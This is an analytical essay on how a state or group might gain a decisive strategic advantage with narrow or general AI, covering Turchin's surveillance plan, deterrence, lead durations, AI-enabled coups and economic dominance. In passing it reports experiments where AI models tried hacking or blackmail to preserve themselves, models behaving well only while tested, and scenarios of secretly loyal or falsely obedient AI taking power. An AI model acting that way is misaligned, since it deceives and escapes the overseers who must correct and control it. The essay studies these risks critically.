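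Hendrycks and Khoja quote a sharper objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or carries on and suffers sabotage, so the threat alone gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that carrying on would also mean paying for much better protection and risking worse attacks. That is true, but it makes the risk of a wider war the real deterrent, and both sides can use that risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might be deterred from carrying out the sabotage it had threatened.

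Zvi thinks the arrangement depends on common knowledge. Each government has to believe in superintelligence, believe its rivals do too, and expect them to take real risks to prevent it. He points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed nobody would go far enough to stop it.

### Deterring a programme that nobody can see

A state pursuing Turchin's plan would be a much less obvious target than one building the large general system that everyone in this debate has in mind. Its intelligence service already has data centres, secret budgets and a reason to hide its work. The state would never have thousands of AIs designing their successors, so it could gain informational dominance without crossing the line Hendrycks proposed. A rival that discovered part of the programme might think the agency was only using better software for its usual work.

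A rival might have a 90 per cent chance of noticing a giant training run but a 10 per cent chance of recognising a narrow intelligence programme for what it is. If sabotage works half the time in either case, the rival has a 45 per cent chance of stopping the training run and a 5 per cent chance of stopping the narrow programme. These figures are illustrative, but the real gap may well be large. If MAIM discouraged states from racing to superintelligence, some might put the money into narrower programmes instead.

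The narrow programme would be easier to stop if it needed the best general models, as the British tests of AI hacking suggest it might, because training those models would require large, visible data centres. But a rival would have to act before the training finished, since a state could afterwards run copies of the model almost anywhere. The rival would also be attacking an ordinary commercial project without knowing whether an intelligence service would ever misuse the result.

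A government can protect itself from a spying programme it hasn't found by assuming that someone is reading its messages. It can change its codes regularly, keep more submarines at sea and give its commanders several independent ways to receive orders. Two recent proposals from RAND researchers apply similar thinking to the race for advanced AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience suits a hidden threat better than MAIM does, because it doesn't require anyone to decide that a rival has gone too far.

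MAIM could even help a state achieve informational dominance. To know when to sabotage a foreign AI project, a government would need to keep spies and software deep inside its rivals' laboratories, ministries and data centres for years. AI Frontiers warns that a state could use this access to steal the technology it was supposed to be monitoring. The state could also use it to look for missiles, and a rival that discovered the intrusion could not tell whether its purpose was monitoring, theft or finding missiles.

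## How long the advantage lasts and whether it can be made permanent

Turchin estimates that a decisive strategic advantage won with narrow AI would last at most about a year. He gives no calculation for this, and in *Narrow AI Nanny* he observes only that competition in AI research is fierce and that general AI is coming. A state with such a lead would have to decide quickly whether to use it, and then find a way to stop its rivals from catching up.

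Pimpale thought a state leading in AI might need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike, by which time a one-year lead would be gone. A state with only a one-year lead would have to rely on something it could deploy much faster than satellites and missiles, which in practice mostly means software.

### How leads end

Theft can end a lead suddenly. For more than five years, the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it along with other NSA tools. A month later, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used EternalBlue in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

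A stolen AI model could be more useful than stolen weapon designs. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union still took four more years to make its own. It had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A trained model is a computer file, so a thief who copies it needs only enough chips to run it.

Rivals can also make the same discovery on their own. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, found a way for people to exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at MIT independently found the same method in 1977. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for attacking ciphers, stayed secret much longer. IBM and the NSA knew of it by 1974, but academics published it only around 1990.

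So a year may be too short an estimate for some narrow fields. But very few people outside government studied cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas thousands of researchers now work on AI, many with the help of AI agents.

A rival can also end an advantage without matching it, as the German navy did when it added a rotor to its cipher machine. A leading state that tells a manufacturer about a software flaw may show its rivals how to exploit it, because they can work out an attack from the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users.

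Companies can partly copy a strong model through "distillation", which means training another model on its answers. They can do this only if they can query the strong model, so a secret agency that doesn't sell access to its model is less likely to have it copied this way.

Even small risks to a lead add up. Suppose leaks, theft, independent discovery, countermeasures and copying each have a 1 per cent chance of ending the lead in any given month. The lead then has a 55 per cent chance of lasting a year and a 5 per cent chance of lasting five years.

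### What makes a lead last

Secrecy prolongs an advantage, as the cryptographers' examples show, and so does control of scarce resources. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, which makes it harder for Chinese developers to run experiments or large numbers of AI agents. Data may be harder to copy than software. If a surveillance tool depends on twenty years of intercepted messages, a rival who steals only the program will gain little.

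Armed forces also take a long time to adopt new tools. Let L be the time by which a rival trails in technology, a the time the leader needs to turn the technology into a working military capability, and b the time the rival needs to do the same. The leader then has the capability to itself for a period of

L + b − a

If the leader is six months ahead in research and both armed forces need two years to field the resulting capability, the leader will have it six months before the rival. With the same research lead, the advantage grows to two and a half years if the leader needs one year and the rival three. But if the leader needs three years and the rival one, the rival will have the capability 18 months before the leader.

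This assumes that the rival wants the same capability. If it only wants to protect itself, it may need far less time.

### The gaps between public models

Leads in general AI have been short. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its capabilities index from March 2023 to June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days. Seventeen models have led since then, for a median of about seven weeks and always for less than 100 days.

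A company can stay ahead for longer than any of its models, because the model that takes the lead is often the company's own newer one. OpenAI led for more than six months, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for another 98. Some leads ended because of score differences too small to be statistically significant, and ignoring those changes would lengthen several leads moderately.

The gap between countries is more relevant to a contest between states. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models in Epoch AI's data, scored 153.2 in May 2026, just below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released six months earlier.

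Another useful measure is how far behind the frontier open-weight models are, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI measured this lag with its general index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used the institute's own hacking tests.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
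|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two leading models of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best models of four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

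The models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce those jumps. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

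Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, whose developers seem to tune them more aggressively for well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap would be closer to eight months. The essay adds that private testers sometimes run open-weight models through outside companies, which may degrade the models' performance and so exaggerate the gap.

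These figures make Turchin's estimate look reasonable for any advantage that comes from general models. If a state's rivals could download a similar model within a year, the state would have to act quickly, and its rivals could use the same months to prepare. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to strengthen their systems.

### What a secret programme might have

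These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. An intelligence agency would not release its models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable ones for safety or commercial reasons.

Public models set a minimum for what the agency's rivals have. If open-weight models trail the public frontier by six months and a secret programme is x months ahead of that frontier, the programme is x + 6 months ahead of a rival that has only open-weight models. Nobody outside the programme knows x. In cryptography, the equivalent lead was once several years, but x could also be negative, because an agency might be slower than the AI companies.

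The value of x probably depends on the kind of tool. An agency would struggle to hide the data centres it needed to train a general model far better than any company's. A specialised program that analyses secret data might need much less computing power, and no public benchmark would reveal that it existed.

### Kokotajlo's hoarded ideas

The publicly visible gaps between AI projects come from an industry that sells access to its inventions. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a project that kept its inventions to itself could get much further ahead, even in a slow takeoff. He put the chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

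He claimed that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 times as fast as it was during the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. At 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be enough.

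To show how a project could get that far ahead, he imagined several projects that each publish or hoard their discoveries. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the largest hoard has more ideas to work with than any other, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries in total. Having more ideas also helps it find new ones, so its hoard grows fastest.

Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. England had failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but he thought secrets leaked much more easily from an entire economy than from an AI project. He also thought investors or a government would support such a project for years without a profit, as Google's parent company had done with DeepMind.

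He overstates the lead in his main scenario. He puts the leader six months ahead and equates this to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. It reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

Supply problems also weaken the historical comparison. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the entire world of 1910, but a reader replied that its tanks would soon have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied enough. Kokotajlo thought the Germans would have conquered western Europe first and adapted its industry. An AI project that was decades ahead would have a similar problem, since it would still depend on a less advanced economy for chips and electricity.

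Other projects might also unite against the leader and deny it their discoveries. Kokotajlo answered that AI research depends on small numbers of talented people talking to one another, which makes it harder to pool than trade, and that a successful coalition would itself be one project with a DSA. Christiano objected that a project that sells its inventions can spend the income on more research, so one that hoards them should fall behind, but he accepted that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. A government can raise taxes instead of selling its secrets, so gaining a DSA by hoarding is more plausible for Turchin's intelligence agency than for a company.

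A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 30 more ideas than its rival, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30-idea lead puts it less than four months behind. Kokotajlo's threshold at that speed is three years, or 300 ideas, so the leader would need a lead in ideas ten times as large.

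He explained the mistake with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. The leading project's lead in time would stay constant in the same way if each project used only its own ideas. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from published research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The relation 2^(L/D), which gives the value of a lead during exponential growth, has the same weakness because it treats the lead, L, as fixed.

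Kokotajlo still thought a DSA was possible in a slow takeoff. He thought that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to get a DSA. He also pointed out that a company wouldn't have to defeat the American government in a war if it could take control through lobbying and other political methods. By then, however, he was more interested in "points of no return", after which people could no longer prevent an AI takeover, even if no one had a DSA yet.

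His correction also weakens Turchin's claim that a secret agency will stay ahead by using everyone else's published work. The agency may always know more than the public, but if most of its progress comes from public research, its rivals will need less time to catch up as the field speeds up.

### Turchin's plan

A leader that can stop everyone else's research doesn't need to keep outpacing them. *Narrow AI Nanny* describes how a state could do this in four steps:

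1. The state gains a DSA and knows that it has one.
2. It uses the advantage to take over the world.
3. It builds a global surveillance system, the "AI police", to control nuclear weapons, biological risks, unauthorised AI research and any other source of global catastrophe.
4. It bans advanced AI research, or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path.

Turchin says he doesn't recommend this plan and that there is "nothing good" about it. He presents it as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent. He would much prefer all countries to set up a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, but he thinks this is unlikely unless a threat such as an approaching asteroid frightens them into it. Even the committee would need AI police. But he ends the paper by suggesting that narrow AI might be the only chance to prevent a hostile superintelligence, which comes close to recommending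 the plan.

The AI police would have to identify every company and researcher able to build dangerous AI and install monitoring tools in every relevant research centre. They would look for early signs of forbidden work and watch suspects more closely. Turchin says they would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots.

The kind of advantage matters because a state that gained its DSA by exposing secrets would already have most of what the AI police need. It could use the same spyware and data analysis on laboratories instead of defence ministries, and after a takeover it could order people to let it in. A program that plans nuclear wars couldn't be reused this way, because it might recommend how to destroy a hidden laboratory but couldn't find one. Turchin accepts that a state with this type of advantage would have to invent something else quickly.

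Other items on his list fall somewhere in between.

| Source of the DSA | Could it find forbidden AI research? | Could it stop the research? |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware and data analysis | Yes | Only with police or soldiers to act on the results |
| Nuclear-strategy program | No | Only by threatening or destroying known sites |
| Cyberweapons | Partly, on computers they can reach | Yes, on those computers |
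| Drone swarms | Hardly, since research happens indoors | Yes, at known sites |

Even the spyware would require a large human staff. Turchin mentions East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, as an example of informational dominance without computers. The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million. At the same ratio, a world of eight billion people would need about 45 million. AI could do much of the watching, but if it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, people would still have to deal with eight million innocent suspects. The Stasi also knew a lot about public discontent in 1989 but couldn't save the government.

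The task has become harder since 2018 because many capable models are already public. AISI notes that once a developer releases a model's weights, people can remove its safeguards and run copies on unmonitored private systems. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models within a year. The AI police could probably watch the large data centres needed to train the most advanced systems, but to control the use of existing models they would have to watch ordinary computers as well.

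### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Turchin took the idea of a machine guardian from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a general AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. The AI would prevent dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to create a better superintelligence. It would also help abolish disease and scarcity, and after at most 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

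Goertzel's argument has five premises. Halting technological progress is not practical. Small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources. People will become less able to monitor and prevent this by themselves. An AI nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good future. Finally, permanent limits on technology are undesirable, so the nanny's rule has to end.

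Goertzel describes his AI nanny as only mildly superhuman, but he also says it would be about as far above people as people are above apes. Turchin objects that such a machine would bring back all the problems of controlling a superintelligence, and he proposes narrow AI to avoid them.

Goertzel accepts that installing the nanny would require something like a world government. Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate, or one party would have to install it without asking the others. A narrow-AI DSA is one way for a single party to do that.

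### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In 2019 Bostrom offered the vulnerable world hypothesis as a more general reason to consider worldwide surveillance. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An example would be a nuclear weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen. According to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he counts an event as devastating if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

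Bostrom thinks the present world could not cope with such a technology. Governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no global authority can make states cooperate, and among billions of people a few will want to cause destruction. Civilisation would therefore need much stronger preventive policing and global governance. His example of such policing is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. AI would check the recordings and alert human officers.

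*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* says that Bostrom advocates mass surveillance with the tag for some "black ball" technologies, though some readers treat the tag as a thought experiment. In certain cases, according to the essay, he thinks the system would have to exist before the technology did. The essay argues that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient for protection against these technologies. Vaccines and protective equipment might deal with an engineered disease without anyone watching the whole population, and a government that sees everything may still have little reason to prevent a pandemic.

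Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs the costs and benefits of worldwide real-time surveillance and concludes that it isn't a good idea as things stand. Among other things, she doubts that many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a good argument against building the system now, but not against Bostrom's conditional claim. If people could make a devastating bomb in a kitchen, one person in ten million would be enough to cause hundreds of explosions.

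### What could go wrong

The most immediate danger in Turchin's plan is a world war started by a state that overestimates its lead. He says the plan means attacking the whole world without the overwhelming superiority that only a superintelligence could provide. A short lead makes such a war more likely, because the government has little time to check its intelligence reports.

The state could instead wait and see. Turchin thinks two superpowers with roughly equal AI might together keep dangerous research under some control, but less effectively, because each would be tempted to rush towards superintelligence to defeat the other. He defends the riskier course by arguing that the alternative may be extinction. This argument depends on his assumption that nobody can make a superintelligence safe. A state that was unsure of this would have much less reason to take that risk.

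A successful takeover could produce a global totalitarian government. Turchin notes that Bostrom has classed this as an existential risk. Past dictatorships have faced foreign enemies and had neighbours their people could escape to. A world government would have neither, and its AI police could find opponents before they organised. Turchin adds that people who fought back anyway might turn to catastrophic terrorism, one of the dangers the system was supposed to prevent.

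Goertzel argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology and needn't apply to his proposed AI nanny, which would be a machine with fixed goals. He says the nanny would also have strong inhibitions against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose, though engineers might not be able to build those inhibitions reliably. Turchin can't use this argument, because his narrow AI has no goals of its own and leaves people in charge. His proposal avoids the problem of controlling a superintelligence but leaves the problem of controlling the people who own the narrow AI.

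Turchin worries about a "mafia state", in which officials use the government's AI for private profit and care mainly about staying in power. Such officials take risks because others will bear the losses, and they make worse strategic decisions. A takeover would also probably have nationalist or sectarian aims, so the winners might neglect AI safety. He still expects them to restrict other people's AI, since they would have just seen how powerful AI can be.

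Corruption among the people who run the AI police would be hard to detect, because centralised surveillance tends to let them watch everyone else without being watched themselves. Turchin suggests a decentralised system in which everybody can watch everybody. Goertzel similarly cites the writer David Brin, who expects surveillance to become mutual. But a state that gained its DSA by reading others' secrets while protecting its own would have to give up that protection. It would also have to publish enough about forbidden research for outsiders to check the inspectors' work, which might help someone do the research.

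The system would also have to keep working for a long time. With a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting Goertzel's 200 years. A 90 per cent chance would require an annual failure risk of about 1 in 1,900.

The threats would also change over time. A government that refused to develop more advanced AI might not recognise new dangers in time, while one that did develop it would face the control problem that the plan was meant to postpone. When critics asked how an AI nanny could detect a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel replied that it would supervise people as an intelligent person might supervise a room of chimpanzees. Turchin's AI police would have no such advantage in intelligence over the researchers they watched, so they would have to rely on human experts to recognise a dangerous idea, and those experts would then know how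 to use it.

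## Where narrow-AI and superintelligence-first scenarios differ

Turchin wants people to stay in charge, so he accepts a smaller and shorter-lived advantage than a superintelligence might give. The table compares his route to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) with the superintelligence-first scenario.

| | Narrow-AI route | Superintelligence-first route |
|---|---|---|
| Who ends up with power | The officials who control a state's intelligence service and armed forces | Whoever controls the superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself |
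| What the technology must do | Expose rivals' secrets, including the positions of nearly all their weapons | Get far ahead of everyone at nearly everything, and turn that into power |
| Assets needed besides AI | Nuclear weapons, sensors, secret data and a large staff | Chips, electricity and a laboratory; the system might acquire the rest |
| Size of the lead | Probably small, and gone within about a year | Possibly enormous and still growing |
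| Violence | Likely if the state has misjudged its lead | Anything from none to human extinction |
| Warning for others | Little, since the work looks like ordinary espionage | Large data centres are visible, but there may be little time to react |
| Most likely failure | A war started by mistake, or misuse by the winners | Loss of control |

A state that gained a decisive advantage through narrow AI would still depend on thousands of analysts, soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. That limits what its leaders can do with their advantage. A superintelligence could do most of this work itself, so its controllers might need hardly anyone else, and if it had its own goals, it might not need its controllers.

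Narrow AI mostly adds to strength that its owner already has. The superintelligence-first scenario has more possible winners, because a system that was good enough at strategy, hacking and making money could obtain what its owner lacked. A government worried about narrow AI can concentrate on a few rival states, while one worried about superintelligence also has to watch companies, including those in its own country.

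A larger lead reduces the need for violence, though it doesn't always make violence less likely. A state that is slightly ahead may have to bomb weapons it can't disable, and its rivals may fight because they think they can win. A state with a huge lead might disarm its rivals without killing anyone. A superintelligence with its own goals could have the same ability but no reason to care how many people died.

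Both routes also depend on a judgement that nobody can fully test beforehand. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin rejects self-improving AI partly because he thinks engineers shouldn't build a potentially explosive system, such as a nuclear reactor with an unpredictable chain reaction, unless they can prove it safe or test it in small steps. This is a sensible standard, but his own plan fails it too, because a state can't disarm part of Russia as a trial and then check the results.

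### Whether narrow AI avoids the alignment problem

The alignment problem is how to make an AI pursue the goals its operators intend. Turchin assumes that nobody can solve it for a self-improving superintelligence. He says this creates a contradiction, because only a powerful general AI could protect the world from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, but it would itself be a danger. He mentions three ways to avoid this: making AI an extension of human minds with no separate agency, building it from copies of human minds, or doing without general intelligence.

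He chooses to do without general intelligence. He also cites Mennen's view that an AI that hadn't gone through an intelligence explosion would be easier to align, because people could monitor its goals more easily and it would interpret those goals more as they do.

A single narrow tool, such as a program that detects missile launchers in photographs, has no plans for the people who use it. But the state in Turchin's scenario would use AI to collect evidence, model the world, predict its rivals' behaviour, choose a strategy and advise its leaders. Even if every part were narrow, almost all the information reaching the leaders could pass through the software.

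An AI system can give harmful advice even if no part of it has goals of its own. Suppose engineers build a planner to minimise the number of enemy warheads that could reach their country. It might recommend a surprise attack during peace talks, because nobody included the value of peace in the measure. Leaders would probably notice and reject that advice, but it would be much harder for them to notice if the planner ranked peaceful options slightly too low in every briefing.

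Human review may not catch such errors. If the software makes 10,000 recommendations a month and 20 contain serious mistakes, staff who carefully check a random 1 per cent have about an 18 per cent chance of seeing any of the 20. They would also have to recognise the mistake, which is hard if the evidence against the recommendation comes from the same software.

One important advantage of narrow AI is that people can find its faults with enough testing. A faulty classifier makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone is watching, whereas a general system that had its own aims and could recognise a test might behave well until the test was over. Amadori and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models tried hacking or blackmail to preserve themselves, although the models weren't capable enough to succeed outside the laboratory.

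Narrow AI is much less likely to deceive its owners, but they can still ask it for the wrong thing. This advantage shrinks as they connect their tools more closely. A set of services that covers every subject, as in Drexler's model, could advise a government on everything. The government's leaders might then be like the managers in Sotala's example, who don't dare go against their AI's advice.

### Whether narrow AI comes first

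Turchin's plan also depends on timing. In the conclusion of *Narrow AI Nanny*, he wrote that "Narrow AI is advancing while AGI is lagging" and that this created an opportunity for a group with a state's resources. That was a fair description of 2018, when AlphaZero had mastered three board games and the Chinese company SenseTime stored data on hundreds of millions of faces, but no program could both write useful software and answer medical questions.

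The field has since moved towards general models, as Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security experts. They say specialised models are already changing warfare, but that more general ones may have the greatest potential to transform international security. They also think the boundary between the two is blurring as general systems take over specialised jobs.

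They argue from history that general-purpose technologies have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, inventors developed the marine chronometer, an accurate ship's clock, for commercial navigation. It let sailors work out their longitude, and European navies could soon threaten countries that had been safe from them.

OpenAI sells general models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the British government's hacking tests support it, since general-purpose models produced the strongest public results of 2026. General models also have more funding. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private investment in American AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, at least ten times the budget that Turchin quoted for the National Security Agency. An agency that builds its own specialised tool has to compete with much better-funded products.

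A state could use a general model as a narrow tool by giving it access only to hacking software and asking it only to break into foreign networks. This would preserve the military part of Turchin's argument, because the state could gain its advantage without waiting for superintelligence, but not the safety part. The model would still have everything else it learned in training, and its operators would mostly be using software to confine a system that is very good at breaking software.

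A general model can be much better at some things than at others. Pruet and colleagues call this "spiky AI" and give cybersecurity as an example. They place it between two simpler cases. In one, AI improves gradually as developers spend more, and a state that is behind has little reason to attack the leader. In the other, AI improves abruptly and gives the leader a decisive advantage, so a state that is behind has a strong reason to attack first. With spiky AI, the danger would depend on which ability had jumped ahead and whether rivals had noticed.

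In planning, a small improvement might make a large difference. Pruet and colleagues describe operations that contain traps, in which an attractive move turns out badly only several moves later. If the trap closes on the eighth move, a planner that looks seven moves ahead will walk into it, while one that looks eight moves ahead will avoid it and can set similar traps for others. This somewhat supports Turchin's idea of a decisive strategy program, though it still assumes that war is enough like a game for the comparison to hold.

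An advantage in one capability may not stay narrow. Pruet and colleagues observe that frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time. If this continues, the first group to reach one important threshold will be the first to reach many. A state whose model became decisive at hacking would soon find it very good at strategy and persuasion too, and would have to deal with the alignment problem Turchin hoped to avoid.

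Armed forces might still get more use out of narrow tools at first. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's military effect depends mainly on how well organisations absorb it. A program that finds launchers in photographs may fit into an existing office more easily than a model that could reorganise the whole service.

Turchin's premise has failed as a forecast about public AI. Secret programs trained on secret data could be an exception, but there is no public evidence either way. A weaker version of his argument can survive, in which AI might give a state a decisive advantage before AI becomes superintelligent. General models make that more plausible than it was in 2018, but they also remove much of the reason to think it would be safe.

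### People who seize power with obedient AI

Some scenarios lie between the two routes. In one, a few people seize power using AI that is general and highly capable but does what they tell it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how the head of a government, an AI company or an army might do this. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, a level they considered far beyond the systems of 2025.

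Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove this limit by replacing those people with systems loyal to one leader. This might happen without anyone openly deciding to allow it. In one of their examples, an army hurriedly buys robots that engineers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

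The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have AI staff build it into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that. The company might eventually sell secretly loyal systems to the armed forces. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep the others from intervening.

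Finally, a few people might keep the best AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough computing power for about 10^23 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run the equivalent of between a million and ten billion human workers. That range is too wide for a precise forecast, but even the lowest figure is 25 times the number of people at the NSA when Turchin was writing.

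A coup in one country doesn't give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. But if it happened in the country with the best AI, the new rulers might then dominate the rest of the world by developing new weapons, stopping other countries' AI projects or growing their own economy much faster. Their regime might also last indefinitely, with AI systems continuing to pursue the rulers' goals after they died.

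Davidson and colleagues say the risk exists whether or not anyone solves the alignment problem. If engineers can make AI obedient, a small group can make it obey them. If engineers fail without realising it, the group may stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal and later takes power for itself. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that a coup attempt by humans would make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the means of seizing power, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control.

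This scenario also shows how Turchin's could get worse. An intelligence agency's staff are one of the main protections against its abuse of power, as Snowden's leaks showed. If the agency replaced most of its 40,000 employees with AI, there would be fewer people who might leak its secrets or object to a takeover.

### An economic lead that grows into dominance

A country might also gain a DSA without attacking or threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the country leading in AI could become so rich that other countries' economies hardly mattered. This would require AI and robots that can do mental and physical work. The country could then use its output to build more of these workers, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising.

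Suppose two groups of countries don't trade with each other, and each group's percentage growth rate is proportional to its output, Y. Output then follows

Y(t) = Y(0) / (1 − kY(0)t)

where k is a constant. This is the same kind of hyperbolic curve as in Bostrom's model of self-improvement. The table shows what happens if one group starts with 60 per cent of world output and the other with 40 per cent. The first column gives the time that has passed as a share of the time the leader's curve takes to reach infinity.

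| Time passed | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

A modest lead becomes overwhelming only near the end, so the leader's final share depends on how far it gets before something limits growth.

The leader also has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so if every other country formed a trading bloc, the bloc would outgrow the United States. Forethought points out that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would rise from 25 to about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

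Even then, other countries could copy the leader's inventions, which is usually easier than inventing them. An American AI company might earn a lot by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, but Germany would then have the robots and know how to make more. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its companies wanted to make. Forethought thinks the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, perhaps after a coup or as part of an alliance against authoritarian countries.

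In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter argued, much as Kokotajlo did, that spying and copying would speed up less than research would. The commenter thought that even a small country with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

Other economic mechanisms don't require an intelligence explosion. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wide use of AI produces experience that improves it and income that pays for more hardware. In some simulations, copying and slow investment let the follower catch up. In others, these feedbacks turn a small lead into extreme dominance.

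Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by acting early, while the gap is small. A follower can delay or prevent dominance that comes from accumulated experience and capital, but is much less likely to stop an intelligence explosion already under way. The simulations cover thousands of combinations of uncertain assumptions, so they are better evidence that dominance is possible than of how likely it is. They also assume that AI can fully replace human workers, and that nobody misuses or loses control of it.

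This route would be slower and more visible than Turchin's, at least at first, and could be much less violent. But Forethought's analysis leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Wealth alone wouldn't disarm them. North Korea, with a tiny share of world output, can still deter a far richer enemy. A country that outgrew the rest of the world would have to turn its wealth into defences or better ways of finding its rivals' nuclear weapons before it had a DSA over them.

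### Which safeguards help

Some safeguards would help in all these cases, while others would work only against people or only against AI with its own goals.

| Safeguard | Narrow-AI state | People with obedient general AI | Superintelligence with its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-protected computers and nuclear command systems | Helps | Helps | Helps until the AI can defeat them |
| Several independent organisations with similar AI | Helps | Helps | Uncertain, since all the systems might be unsafe |
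| Courts, legislatures and officials who can refuse orders | Helps | Helps if AI hasn't replaced them | Helps little after it escapes control |
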